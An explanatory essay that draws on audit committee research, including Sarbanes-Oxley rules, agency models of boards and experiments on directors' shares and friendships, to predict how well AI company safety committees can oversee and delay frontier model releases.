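# What research on audit committees predicts about AI company safety committees that can delay a model release

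## Audit committees, AI safety committees and the comparison between them

An audit committee is a small group of directors on a company's board who oversee its financial reporting, its internal controls and the outside accounting firm that audits its books. Almost every company with shares on a US stock exchange must have one. A few AI companies have set up similar committees to oversee how they test and release their models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, can halt a release. Safety committees are too few and too new for anyone to have studied large numbers of them, but decades of research on audit committees may help predict when part-time outsiders succeed in stopping managers from doing what they want.

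### Boards and outside directors

Shareholders own a company but do not run it, so they elect a board of directors to oversee the managers who do. *Audit Committee Effectiveness* (DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues, 2002), a review of the research, lists the board's usual tasks as monitoring the chief executive and other top managers, approving strategy and monitoring the control system. This oversight is meant to address what economists call the agency problem, which is that managers (the agents) may not act in the interests of the owners (the principals). Because the full board meets only occasionally, it delegates the detailed work to committees of its own members.

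An outside director is one who does not work for the company. Outside directors are not always independent, because a director whose law firm bills the company every month still counts as an outsider. Accounting researchers call such people "grey" directors, and DeZoort and colleagues point out that dividing directors only into insiders and outsiders is inadequate under the exchanges' own definitions.

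### A year on an audit committee

New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rules require an audit committee to have at least three members and set most of its schedule. Every quarter, the members meet with managers and the auditor to review the financial statements. They may meet by telephone, but the company may not poll them individually instead. They also discuss the company's earnings announcements and its policies for managing risk. At least once a year, the auditor gives them a report on the audit firm's quality controls and all its relationships with the company.

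Audit committees also meet periodically with managers, the outside auditor and the internal auditors (staff or contractors who check the company's controls) separately, on the theory that people raise more problems when the others are absent. They must ask the outside auditor about problems during the audit, including any limits on its access to information and any serious disagreements with managers. The NYSE suggests also asking about corrections the auditor proposed but then dropped as too small to matter.

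The federal disclosure rule in eCFR's *Corporate governance* (eCFR is the US government's online code of regulations) requires the audit committee to state each year whether it recommended that the board include the audited accounts in the annual report. The members' names appear below the statement. This recommendation is the closest an audit committee comes to release authority. It isn't a veto, though a company whose committee withheld it would face questions.

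Audit committee members do this work part-time. DeZoort and colleagues cite a directors' association that in 2000 suggested four half-day meetings a year. Meetings may become less frequent, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Wharton academics criticise the plan in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

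### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

The SEC began encouraging audit committees in 1940, and the exchanges began requiring them in the 1970s. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 301 directed the SEC to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee lacked certain powers and protections. The SEC's resulting rule, *Listing standards relating to audit committees* (eCFR), is still in force. A company that breaks it gets a chance to fix the violation before it can lose its listing.

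Every audit committee member must be independent. Members may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company apart from their pay as directors, and they may not be affiliated with it, which roughly means controlling it or being an executive of a business under the same control. In *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the SEC rejected requests to exempt trivial payments because Congress had written "any". It also counted fees paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or consultancy where the member is a partner. NYSE also excludes anyone who was employed by the company in the past three years, or who received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting director's fees and pensions.

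These tests of formal independence have gaps. A chief executive's old friend can pass all of them. *Audit Committee Composition and Effectiveness* (Malik, 2014) lists social ties with the chief executive among the subjects that emerged in research after 2002 and that the Act does not address. Under NYSE rules, even a large shareholding does not by itself prevent a director from counting as independent, because the aim is independence from management. That makes sense for overseeing accounts, since a large shareholder wants honest ones, but less sense for deciding on a model release, because a director with a large stake may gain from the release just as the chief executive does.

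The committee, not the managers, appoints the outside auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management. The SEC reasoned that an auditor who sees managers as the employer, with the power to hire and fire, may not have the right incentive to raise concerns. The U.S. Code also requires the auditor to tell the committee about the company's critical accounting policies, any alternative treatments discussed with managers, the treatment the auditor prefers, and important written exchanges with managers, such as a list of errors they left uncorrected. Committee members therefore learn about the alternatives and the auditor's view of them without having to know what to ask.

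An auditor who finds a possible illegal act must also make sure that the committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers and the board fail to deal with it, and the failure is serious enough to affect the auditor's report or make the auditor resign. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must notify the SEC, whether or not the auditor resigns.

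The committee must also set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's running costs, in amounts that the committee decides. Newly listed companies can phase in independence, with one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

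The rules on expertise are less strict. Federal law doesn't require an audit committee to include a "financial expert", but an SEC rule under Section 407 of the Act requires the company to disclose whether the committee has at least one, and either name that person or explain why there is none. According to Malik, the Act's criteria are education and experience as, for example, an accountant, an auditor or a chief financial officer. NYSE rules go further, requiring every member to be financially literate, or become so within a reasonable time, and at least one to have accounting or related financial management expertise. The company's own board judges whether members meet these requirements.

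### What counts as an effective committee

DeZoort and colleagues define an effective audit committee as one whose qualified members have the authority and resources to protect stakeholders, and who do so through diligent oversight of financial reporting, internal controls and risk management. They break this into four components:

- Composition: the members' independence, expertise, integrity and objectivity.
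- Authority: the committee's responsibilities and its influence, which it gets from the board, federal law and the exchanges.
- Resources: enough members, and access to managers, auditors and lawyers.
- Diligence: the will to prepare, ask questions and pursue the answers.

A committee needs diligence to turn its composition, authority and resources into oversight. Diligence is also the hardest of the four to observe, and researchers often count meetings instead. One limitation of the literature, according to the review, is that it looks almost entirely at the traits of individual members, although committees act as groups. One domineering member can take up the whole meeting, or the others can leave everything to the only accountant among them.

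Nobody can measure "protected stakeholders" directly, so researchers use stand-ins, and most of the evidence depends on four of them.

The most common measure of earnings management is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. They arise because accountants record a sale when the company makes it, not when the customer pays, and spread the cost of a machine over the years it is used. Most accruals are legitimate, so researchers estimate how large they should be and treat the remainder as a sign of earnings management. The usual method is based on a model that Jennifer Jones, an accounting researcher, published in 1991.

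Suppose a company reports a profit of $12 million but took in only $5 million of cash from its operations. Its accruals are $7 million. Its sales grew by $40 million over the year and it owns $100 million of plant and equipment. Records of similar companies suggest that each extra dollar of sales normally adds 15 cents of accruals (customers who have yet to pay), and that each dollar of equipment normally subtracts 4 cents (wear and tear, a cost with no cash going out). Then:

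normal accruals = 0.15 × $40m − 0.04 × $100m = $2m

abnormal accruals = $7m − $2m = $5m

If the company has $200 million of assets, that is 2.5% of assets and more than 40% of the reported profit. Managers may have booked next year's sales early, or one large customer may have paid in January instead of December. Researchers can't tell which from the figure alone, so it means little for any one company, and they compare averages across hundreds or thousands of companies. Many ignore whether the figure is positive or negative, because managers sometimes push profit down in a good year to save some for a bad one.

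Restatements are firmer evidence, because the company has admitted that its published accounts were wrong, but many of them correct honest mistakes. Fraud cases, which in the US usually means cases the SEC has brought, leave less doubt about intent, but they are rare and cover only the people who got caught. Material weaknesses show up earlier, sometimes before any error has happened. Restatements and material weaknesses both depend on somebody finding the problem and disclosing it, so a committee that looks hard for problems may raise the count for a while, and a lax committee may have a clean record.

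Two reviews of this literature reach favourable conclusions about audit committees. Ghafran and O'Sullivan (2013), in *The governance role of audit committees*, see a consensus that independence and financial expertise improve the quality of accounts, and that committees with these traits also tend to seek more extensive outside audits. Malik reaches much the same conclusion about studies using post-2002 data. Both reviews are summaries and should not settle the matter, because companies choose their own directors, and a company that already wants honest accounts may be more likely to recruit demanding directors.

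### From testing to launch

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests. Staff, sometimes with outside testers, test it during training and more heavily towards the end, checking whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or evade the people supervising it. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's safety policy. If the model comes close to a threshold, they add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Typically, a group of employees then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and senior executives decide whether to release the model. The company often releases it to its own staff first, then to selected customers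 and then to everyone. A board committee could approve the thresholds before anyone knows the results, demand more tests or stronger safeguards once the results arrive, refuse the launch, or order the company to restrict a model already in use. A committee that first hears of a model in launch week can only intervene late, which is more disruptive because the company has by then promised dates to customers and is watching its rivals.

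### The comparison

Audit committees and AI safety committees both consist of outsiders who meet a few times a year to check technical judgments made by people who gain from a favourable answer. A finance chief might estimate that 3% of customers will never pay, when an estimate of 5% would wipe out the year's profit growth. A head of research might judge that a new model's safeguards are good enough, when a different judgment would cost the company two months of sales. The SEC justified independent audit committees by the pressure on managers to meet short-term market expectations, and by pay that rewards a rising share price. An AI company racing its competitors faces similar pressures. DeZoort and colleagues note that audit committees meet only periodically, work from limited second-hand information and know less about the company than its managers do. Much the same is true of safety committees.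 The parallel is not exact, because accountants have settled rules for what a correct answer looks like and model testers mostly do not, but it is close enough for research on audit committees to provide some evidence about safety committees.

Whether outsiders can check a judgment like this plausibly depends on three conditions, each of which researchers have tested on audit committees. The first is independence, particularly whether formally independent members are also independent in substance. The second is expertise, meaning whether members can tell a weak argument from a strong one without help from the person making it. The third is information access, meaning how easily, early and directly members learn what managers and staff know. In the DeZoort framework, independence and expertise are part of composition, and information access is part of resources.

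Authority is a fourth condition, and the two kinds of committee get it from different sources. Under Section 301, federal law gives an audit committee control over the auditor, a complaints channel and a budget, and managers cannot take these powers away. AI safety has no equivalent law, so a safety committee has only the powers that the company's own documents and undertakings give it. No statute provides it with an outside examiner that it alone can hire and dismiss. Researchers who study listed US companies can largely take authority for granted, because the law has set the same minimum for all these companies for two decades. Their findings on independence, expertise and information therefore come from committees that already had real power, and apply to a safety committee only if it has release authority that the chief executive cannot quietly withdraw.

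## Theory: why an independent committee may be told less

Economists explain boards of outsiders mainly as a way to stop managers from approving their own proposals. But outsiders get most of their information from those managers, and in several economic models a tougher board learns less.

### Proposing a decision and approving it

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (checking the results and setting rewards). It calls initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". Its hypothesis is that when the people who manage decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give control to somebody else. The paper finds this pattern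 in listed companies, large law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and charities. Its evidence is a survey of how organisations are arranged, not a statistical test, but the hypothesis fits a wide range of cases. A safety committee with release authority is another example of this separation, since researchers and product managers propose a launch and carry it out, and the committee can refuse to ratify it.

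The separation has a drawback, because managers hold what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. A researcher who has spent three months watching a model misbehave in tests knows things that a short presentation can't convey. Fama and Jensen expect the boards of listed companies to cope by including several top managers, who report on one another, and by asking lower-level managers about the people above them. They also expect boards to protect these sources, so that a chief executive needs the board's consent to fire a manager who sits on it.

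Nonprofit boards have less of this inside knowledge. A badly run listed company may face a takeover, and Fama and Jensen argue that this threat makes it safe to let insiders sit on the board. Nobody can take over a nonprofit by buying its shares, so its board usually has few or no employees as voting members. University trustees, for example, rely on faculty reports and outside peer reviews, which they receive under formal rules. By the same logic, a nonprofit committee like OpenAI's has more reason to exclude employees and more need for another way to learn what they know.

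### Why a chief executive might stop talking

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth investigating, but the board knows only if it finds out by itself or the chief executive tells it. Directors have time to study only one set, so they learn nothing useful if they don't know which one to study. The chief executive's favourite project differs somewhat from the one that is best for shareholders, and the chief executive also enjoys being in charge.

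The board then decides how hard to monitor. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project; otherwise, the chief executive picks it after hearing the board's advice. Independent directors monitor harder because opposing the chief executive does them less harm. Well-informed directors also monitor harder, because they have more to gain from taking over. A chief executive who shares information therefore gets better advice but runs a greater risk of losing control of the decision.

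Let V be the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without useful advice, and v the smaller uncertainty that remains with it (both are variances, or average squared errors). Let I be the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b the value the chief executive places on staying in control. Sharing information raises the chance of being overruled by I × v, so the chief executive shares it only if:

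V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

The left side is the benefit of better advice. The right side is the extra chance of being overruled, multiplied by the loss of control. The loss is slightly smaller than b because a board that takes over chooses more accurately if it is informed. If b is large enough, the chief executive tells the board everything when its independence is below a certain level and nothing when it is above that level. The more the chief executive values control, the lower that level is.

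Shareholders may therefore do best with a board just friendly enough to be told the truth. But they do better with a fully independent board if only a very friendly one would be told anything and the board has a reasonable chance of learning the facts by itself.

Adams and Ferreira doubt that punishing chief executives for silence works, because directors with little time may not know what to ask for, and a chief executive who reports nothing may really have nothing to report. A safety committee can partly get around this. Its members know that the company should have tested whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, so they can demand the results, though they can't demand a memo they have never heard of.

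The model implies something different for boards that only monitor, which Adams and Ferreira compare to audit committees. Such a board gives no advice, so the chief executive gains little by sharing information with it. Unless b is very small, the chief executive tells the board nothing however friendly it is, and shareholders lose nothing by making it fully independent. The danger of too much independence therefore applies mainly to a safety committee whose members also advise on strategy. A committee that only checks releases can be as strict as it likes, but it needs its own sources of information or rules that force disclosure.

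### When outsiders should decide

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, ask who should control a decision when each side knows something the other does not. Insiders and outside directors must choose the scale of the firm, a number that could represent any strategic choice, such as how widely to release an AI model. The most profitable number is the sum of a part that insiders know and a part that outsiders can learn with effort. Profit falls by the square of the distance from that number. Outsiders want the most profitable number, while insiders want a larger one. Whichever side has control can make the choice or delegate it to the other.

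Suppose the insiders' part could be anything from 0 to 12, and they want to overshoot by 2. This example leaves out the outsiders' part for now. Outsiders who hear nothing choose 6, and their average loss is 12. Insiders can't credibly report an exact figure, because they would inflate it. They can credibly report only whether the figure is above or below 2. Outsiders then choose 7 if it is above and 1 if it is below. An insider whose figure is exactly 2 wants 4, which is halfway between 1 and 7, so insiders with higher or lower figures don't gain by lying. This vague report cuts the average loss to 7. Outsiders do better by delegating the decision, because insiders then overshoot by 2 every time and the loss is 4.

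If insiders want to overshoot by 4, they can't credibly report anything. Outsiders lose 12 by deciding without the insiders' information and 16 by delegating, so they should decide. A serious conflict of interest therefore makes insiders' reports less informative and strengthens the case for taking the decision away from them. In both models, harm counts only as lost profit. A defective AI model can also harm people who own no shares, so a committee that represents the public may disagree with managers more sharply than a profit-minded board would. Sharper disagreement favours outside control in the Harris and Raviv model, even when outsiders know little, and makes managers less likely to be candid in the Adams and Ferreira model.

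Outsiders also need an incentive to learn. Harris and Raviv cite an estimate that an outside director gains about 11 cents for every $1,000 increase in a company's value. A director whose week of study saved the company $5 million would gain about $550. Adding directors makes this worse, because each one can leave the reading to the others. If a director's share of the benefit is too small to justify even the first bit of effort, nobody learns anything. In practice, conscience and reputation presumably provide some of the missing incentive, but the model leaves them out.

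Control by uninformed outsiders does no harm if what insiders know matters more than their bias, because the outsiders delegate and the result is the same as under insider control. Outsider control does harm when the insiders' information is what Harris and Raviv call critical, meaning so important that outsiders would always delegate even after informing themselves. Insiders with control would sometimes delegate to well-informed outsiders, which makes full use of what the outsiders know, whereas under outsider control the insiders always choose, after hearing only a vague version of what the outsiders learned. In other cases, informed outsiders keep too many decisions for themselves, and shareholders would have been better off if the outsiders had learned nothing.

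Harris and Raviv apply a version of the model to audit committees and conclude that requiring outsider control is unlikely to make earnings reports more accurate. They assume that managers know everything about earnings that committee members know. Members accept the managers' figure unless the managers' bias is very large. But this version leaves out the outside auditor, so it fits a safety committee without its own examiner better than it fits a real audit committee.

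Raheja (2005), in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*, adds a way to get insiders to talk. Insiders know more about the quality of projects, and outsiders help choose the next chief executive, so an insider who wants the job has a reason to reveal that a project is bad. As Harris and Raviv summarise the model, it is impractical for outsiders to evaluate a project without such help. Adding insiders increases rivalry for the top job but also gives insiders more influence over which projects go ahead. Adding outsiders to balance them makes it harder for outsiders to coordinate, so the best mix differs between companies. Raheja warned that rules requiring a high share of outsiders could be disastrous for some of them, according to Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005). A safety committee with no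 say over who becomes chief executive can't use the prospect of promotion to get insiders to talk.

### A release decision in numbers

An invented example shows how information, expertise and independence interact. A new model has a 10% chance of a serious defect. Releasing a defective model causes a loss of 100, while delaying any model causes a loss of 20 and prevents the harm from a defect. With no other evidence, the committee always releases the model, because the expected loss from release is 10% of 100, or 10, which is less than the loss of 20 from delay.

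Now add a test that flags 80% of defective models and 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are defective and 900 are sound:

- The test flags 80 defective models and 90 sound ones, so a flagged model has an 80 in 170 chance of being defective, or 47%. Releasing it costs 47 on average, so the committee delays.
- The test clears 20 defective models and 810 sound ones. A cleared model has a 2.4% chance of being defective. Releasing it costs 2.4 on average, so the committee releases.
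- The 170 delays cost 3,400 and the 20 missed defects cost 2,000. That makes 5,400 in total, or 5.4 per model.

Suppose managers pass on only half the flags, chosen at random. The committee now sees 85 flags, 40 of them on defective models. It delays those 85 models, at a cost of 1,700. Of the other 915 models, 60 (6.6%) are defective. That risk is low enough that the committee still releases them, and the 60 defects cost 6,000. The total is 7,700, or 7.7 per model.

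Members who receive every flag but can't interpret them do no better than members who receive none. They release every model, for a loss of 10. Members who understand the flags but weigh the harm at 30% of its true size, perhaps out of loyalty to the chief executive, do the same. They put the loss from releasing a flagged model at 14 (30% of 47), which is less than the 20 from delaying it.

| Flags that reach the committee | Members understand flags and weigh the harm in full | Members can't interpret flags, or weigh the harm at 30% |
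|---|---|---|
| All | 5.4 | 10 |
| Half, at random | 7.7 | 10 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

In this example the three conditions are complements, meaning each is worth more when the others are present. Getting all the flags instead of half saves 2.3 if members are expert and independent, and nothing otherwise. Independence saves 4.6 if members understand every flag, 2.3 if they see only half, and nothing if they can't interpret them.

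The zeros arise because the committee can only release or delay. Partial independence can be enough. Releasing a flagged model has an expected harm of 47 and delaying it loses 20, so any committee that weighs the harm at more than 42.5% of its true size will delay. A friendly committee that weighs the harm at 50% and hears everything therefore has an expected loss of 5.4, compared with 7.7 for a fully independent committee that hears half. This is a simple example of the Adams and Ferreira trade-off. The friendly committee has little margin for error, though. If a flag meant only a 35% chance of a defect, it would count the expected harm of 35 as 17.5 and release the model, even though delaying would be better.

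In the example, the critical information cost is the most that outsiders can spend on learning before their control does more harm than good. If managers would release regardless of the test, this cost is 4.6, the amount by which informed outsiders improve the result. Suppose learning costs 6. A committee that pays it brings the total to 11.4, which is worse than having no committee. A committee that gives up on learning and approves everything has no effect, and one that blocks releases without evidence costs 20 per model. If managers would delay flagged models anyway, the critical cost is zero, because the committee only duplicates their work. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas later used company data to test whether outside directors help when information costs little and hurt when it costs a lot.

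### If managers choose which flags to hide

Managers who withhold half the flags are unlikely to choose them at random. They may know from other evidence which flags are false alarms. If they filter honestly, dropping 85 of the 90 false alarms and passing on every other flag, the committee delays 80 defective models and 5 sound ones. The cost falls to 3.7, which is lower than if they passed on every flag.

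Managers could also pass on 85 false alarms and hide all 80 real ones, which would make them look candid while protecting the launches most at risk. Members who trusted the flags would delay 85 sound models and release all 100 defective ones, for a loss of 11.7 per model, which is worse than having no committee. The committee could not tell the two cases apart, because it would receive 85 flags in either.

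Suppose members know that managers have run a test but haven't shown them the result. If managers always show clear results, a missing one means a flag, and members should delay the release. Managers then have good reason to keep showing clear results. But if managers never show any results, members learn nothing from a missing one. The chance of a defect is still 10%, so they should release the model, and managers have no reason to start showing results. Either habit is therefore self-sustaining. A rule that nothing launches until the committee has seen the full result can move a company to the better habit, as long as members know that the test exists and managers can't fake the outcome.

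Harris and Raviv describe a related model by Gillette and colleagues, in which uninformed outsiders can veto projects that informed insiders always want. When the average project is bad, either outsiders veto everything or only good projects get through. The second outcome was far more common in Gillette and colleagues' experiments. Harris and Raviv suspect that if the average project were good, outsiders would approve everything. A committee that believes most models are safe is in the same position as those outsiders, so managers can get what they want without telling it anything.

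Managers' concern for their own jobs also affects what they hide. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues in which the chief executive determines what the board learns. If the board fires chief executives who don't launch a project, some will launch bad projects to keep their jobs. The board can remove that temptation by promising to keep the chief executive, but it then gives up the chance to replace a bad one. An AI company that judges its research head by the number of launches creates the same temptation.

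### If members expect to lose their seats

The example so far assumes that committee members lose nothing personally by delaying a release. In a model by Warther, which Adams and colleagues also survey, each director privately receives some evidence about the chief executive. A director who reveals bad news risks losing their seat if most of the others disagree, so several worried directors may each stay quiet.

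In the release example, delaying a flagged model avoids an expected harm of 47 but loses 20, for an expected net benefit of 27. Members who count the risk of removal as a personal loss of more than 27 will release it. If they also count only 60% of the harm, a personal loss of just over 8 is enough. Such members may even prefer not to see the test results, because approval is easier to defend if they haven't seen them.

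The pressure may be greatest when the company is doing well. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Hermalin and Weisbach in which a successful chief executive is hard to replace and can bargain for a less independent board. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found that boards were less independent where chief executives had served longer or owned more shares, but another found no significant link with length of service. If the model is right, a safety committee would be weakest after a run of popular releases.

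Reputation may have the opposite effect. Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors, most of whom have important jobs elsewhere, want to be known as people who can control decisions. But the penalty they describe for failure depends on takeovers, which a nonprofit doesn't face. A director known for blocking launches may also get fewer invitations to join other boards.

Even a conscientious member may approve a doubtful release to keep the seat. Suppose a committee can delay one model before the chief executive replaces its members with people who never delay anything. Delaying an ordinary flagged model saves 27, while delaying one that is certainly defective saves 80. If the committee thinks the chance that a certainly defective model will come later is more than about one in three, it does better to approve the ordinary flagged one.

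## Experiments: how committee members judge a dispute

In the models in the previous section, theorists can change a member's loyalty, knowledge or financial stake one at a time, and experimenters can do something similar with people. They give directors, or students playing directors, a written case in which managers want a flattering figure and an auditor wants a lower one, and ask which side they would take. If the experimenters randomly assign who holds shares or who is a friend of the chief executive, the groups should be alike on average in every other way. A difference in their answers too large to be chance then shows that the shares or the friendship caused it. Researchers who work from company records can rarely be so sure, because companies choose their own directors.

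Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in auditing, so the experiments on expertise compare people whose expertise already differed.

### Knowing about auditing

DeZoort and Salterio (2001), in *The effects of corporate governance experience and financial-reporting and audit knowledge*, asked 68 Canadian audit committee members to judge a dispute about "substance over form", the principle that accounts should reflect a deal's economic effect rather than its legal label. For example, if a company "sells" a warehouse and promises to buy it back next year at a higher price, the contract is a sale but the substance is a loan. In the case, the auditor argued for substance and the managers disagreed.

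According to DeZoort and colleagues, members with more experience as independent directors and members who knew more about auditing were more likely to support the auditor. Members who combined board service with a senior management job were more likely to support the managers. Neither knowledge of financial accounting nor general problem-solving ability was significantly associated with which side members supported. Because these are correlations, working as an executive may teach people to see a dispute from the manager's side, or people who already see it that way may become executives.

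Other experiments also suggest that experience in auditing or accounting matters. DeZoort had earlier asked 87 members of US audit committees to evaluate a company's internal controls. Those who had done auditing or control work agreed more with professional auditors and with one another. Malik describes a 2010 experiment by Pomeroy in which members investigated an accounting decision more thoroughly if it was more aggressive or if they had more accounting experience. Knowing about negotiation affected how uncomfortable they felt but didn't make them investigate further.

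For a safety committee, the nearest equivalent of audit knowledge is knowing how people test models, including how hard testers must work to bring out a dangerous ability and how little a failed attempt may prove. A distinguished machine-learning researcher who has never run such a test may resemble the audit committee members who understood accounting but not auditing.

Financial experts also focus on different items than other committee members do. *Evaluating financial reporting quality* (McDaniel, Martin and Maines, 2002) compared 20 audit-firm managers, standing in for financial experts, with 18 executive MBA graduates, standing in for members who are merely financially literate. Both groups rated the quality of financial reporting. The experts concentrated on less prominent items that recur, and the literate group on prominent items that don't. (An example of the first kind is the estimate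 of how many customers won't pay, and of the second, the closure of a factory.) Each group also gave comparatively lower ratings to the kind of item it concentrated on.

McDaniel and colleagues conclude that adding experts is likely to change what a committee discusses and may change its overall verdict. They didn't put experts and non-experts together, so the study can't show who would win the argument. But it suggests that a safety committee without experts might spend its meeting on one alarming conversation with the model and never ask whether the routine tests gave the model enough time and the right tools.

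### Shares and options

Auditors may not own shares in a company they audit, but many investors want the directors who oversee the auditor to own some. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, tested the effect of such ownership in experimental markets, with students as the audit committee members. Some students received no stock-like pay, some received a bonus linked to current shareholders' wealth, and some received a bonus linked to future shareholders' wealth. Overstated profit lets current shareholders sell their shares for more, while understated profit lets future shareholders buy them for less.

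The students with a stake in current shareholders' wealth preferred aggressive reporting, and those with a stake in future shareholders' wealth preferred overly conservative reporting. Students with no such stake were the most objective. Magilke and colleagues conclude that paying only cash gives the strongest incentive for unbiased reporting. The experiment let them observe bias directly instead of inferring it from a proxy such as abnormal accruals. But the students had no reputation as directors to protect, and having one might have made them less biased.

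*The Influence of Director Stock Ownership and Board Discussion Transparency* (Rose, Mazza and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with real directors. Chief executives and board chairs forwarded the invitation to about 150 people, of whom 84 took part. The analysis covers the 72 who finished and correctly answered questions about the set-up. They averaged 31 years of business experience and 2.7 current board seats, but 0.64 audit committee seats, which means many were not on an audit committee at the time.

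Each director imagined serving on the board of Biomeasure, a fictitious company whose managers had booked $2.2 million of revenue from long-term service contracts. The head of internal audit had compelling evidence that only $1.4 million was justified. The managers forcefully refused to change the figure. The researchers kept the disputed amount below the level at which the outside auditor would care, because otherwise the directors would have had little choice but to correct it. (The paper gives the gap as $1.2 million, which is a slip in subtraction.)

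The experiment randomly assigned directors either to own no shares or to be required to own shares worth at least four times their annual cash pay. It also randomly varied whether detailed minutes would show shareholders and auditors what the board had said. The directors then gave the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that they would order the correction. The table subtracts their answers from 100% to show the average likelihood of siding with the managers.

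| | Discussion stays private | Shareholders and auditors learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Director owns no shares | 37% | 46% |
| Director owns shares | 63% | 34% |

In private, owning shares made directors about 26 percentage points more likely to side with the managers. Each group had only 17 to 20 people, so this estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 39 points, calculated from the published averages and spreads. The effect disappeared when outsiders would find out. Directors with shares became 29 points less likely to side with the managers, and directors without shares became 9 points more likely to, though that rise could easily be chance.

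Rose and colleagues explain this by reputation. They argue that a director who owns shares and approves an inflated figure looks greedy if people find out. Afterwards, the researchers asked the directors how siding with the managers would affect their reputations, on a scale from −5 (major harm) to 5 (major benefit). Directors with shares averaged −1.2 when the discussion would be made public and −0.2 when it wouldn't. Those without shares gave answers close to zero in both cases. The researchers had also predicted that directors without shares would side with the managers more often when the discussion was public, to avoid a dispute that might hurt the share price. These directors expected the price to fall, but the data don't show that this changed their decisions.

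The timing of the reward also seems to matter. In *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements*, Bierstaker and colleagues (2012) gave 56 experienced audit committee members from public companies a dispute between managers and the outside auditor, and varied how the company paid its committee members. Malik reports that members were more likely to support the auditor when their pay included long-term stock options. This fits the student experiment, in which people with a stake in the future preferred lower profits now.

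Real companies show a similar pattern. Keune and Johnstone (2015), in *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, studied errors that companies had found in their accounts but could choose not to correct. Where audit committee members held more short-term options, managers were more likely to be able to leave an error uncorrected when correcting it would have lowered profit and made the company miss analysts' forecasts. Where members held more long-term options, managers were more likely to leave errors uncorrected when correcting them would have raised profit.

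Studies disagree about whether equity pay improves accounts overall. Among those Malik reviews, Archambeault and colleagues found more restatements at companies that gave audit committee members options, whether short-term or long-term, while Dey and Liu found better reporting where members received more stock-based pay. MacGregor also found results favourable to share ownership, though they varied with the chief executive's incentives. All three studies use company records, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments. The effect of equity probably depends on when members can cash it in and who will learn how they voted.

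### Friends of the chief executive

Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, asked 56 experienced US directors to imagine serving on the board of a biotech company. As Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* describes the case, the company was heading for profits about $5 million below the $805 million that analysts expected. The chief executive would get a bonus of 30% of base pay if profits reached $810 million, and more above that. The only way to raise profits was to cut the $40 million research budget, and each $1 million cut added one percentage point to the chance of losing ground to competitors. A $5 million cut would therefore meet the analysts' forecast, while a $10 million cut would also trigger the bonus.

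The researchers told about a third of the directors that they had no personal connection with the chief executive, and told the rest that they were the chief executive's friends. Half of the second group were also told that they had disclosed the friendship to the board, managers and shareholders.

| | Average cut to research | Directors who cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| Not a friend | $3.5 million | 6% |
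| Friend, not disclosed | $5.8 million | 28% |
| Friend, disclosed | $9.7 million | 62% |

Friendship made directors more generous to the chief executive, and disclosing the friendship made them even more generous. According to The Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014), the researchers attributed the effect of disclosure to "moral license," meaning that directors who had been honest about the friendship felt free to act on it. In a second experiment, MBA students played the shareholders, whom disclosure is meant to warn, and they were more likely to agree with the cuts when the directors had disclosed the friendship.

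The percentages fit groups of 17, 18 and 21 directors, in which 1, 5 and 13 respectively made the large cut to research. If four of those 13 had chosen differently, the figure for disclosed friends would have been 43%, not 62%. The evidence that disclosure backfires is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that friendship matters. The case also involved no auditor and no false figure. Cutting research is legal, so the experiment measures directors' willingness to do the chief executive a favour at the company's risk. A friend on a safety committee might do something similar by approving an early launch.

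The result may not hold for every kind of director. Norman, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Director friendships with the CEO*, ran an experiment with directors of nonprofits. Those who had never served on a company's board managed earnings less for a chief executive who was a friend than for one who wasn't, and disclosing the friendship did not make them more willing to do so. This is mildly encouraging for a safety committee of a nonprofit's board, but only if its members come from the nonprofit world, because experienced company directors may bring their habits with them.

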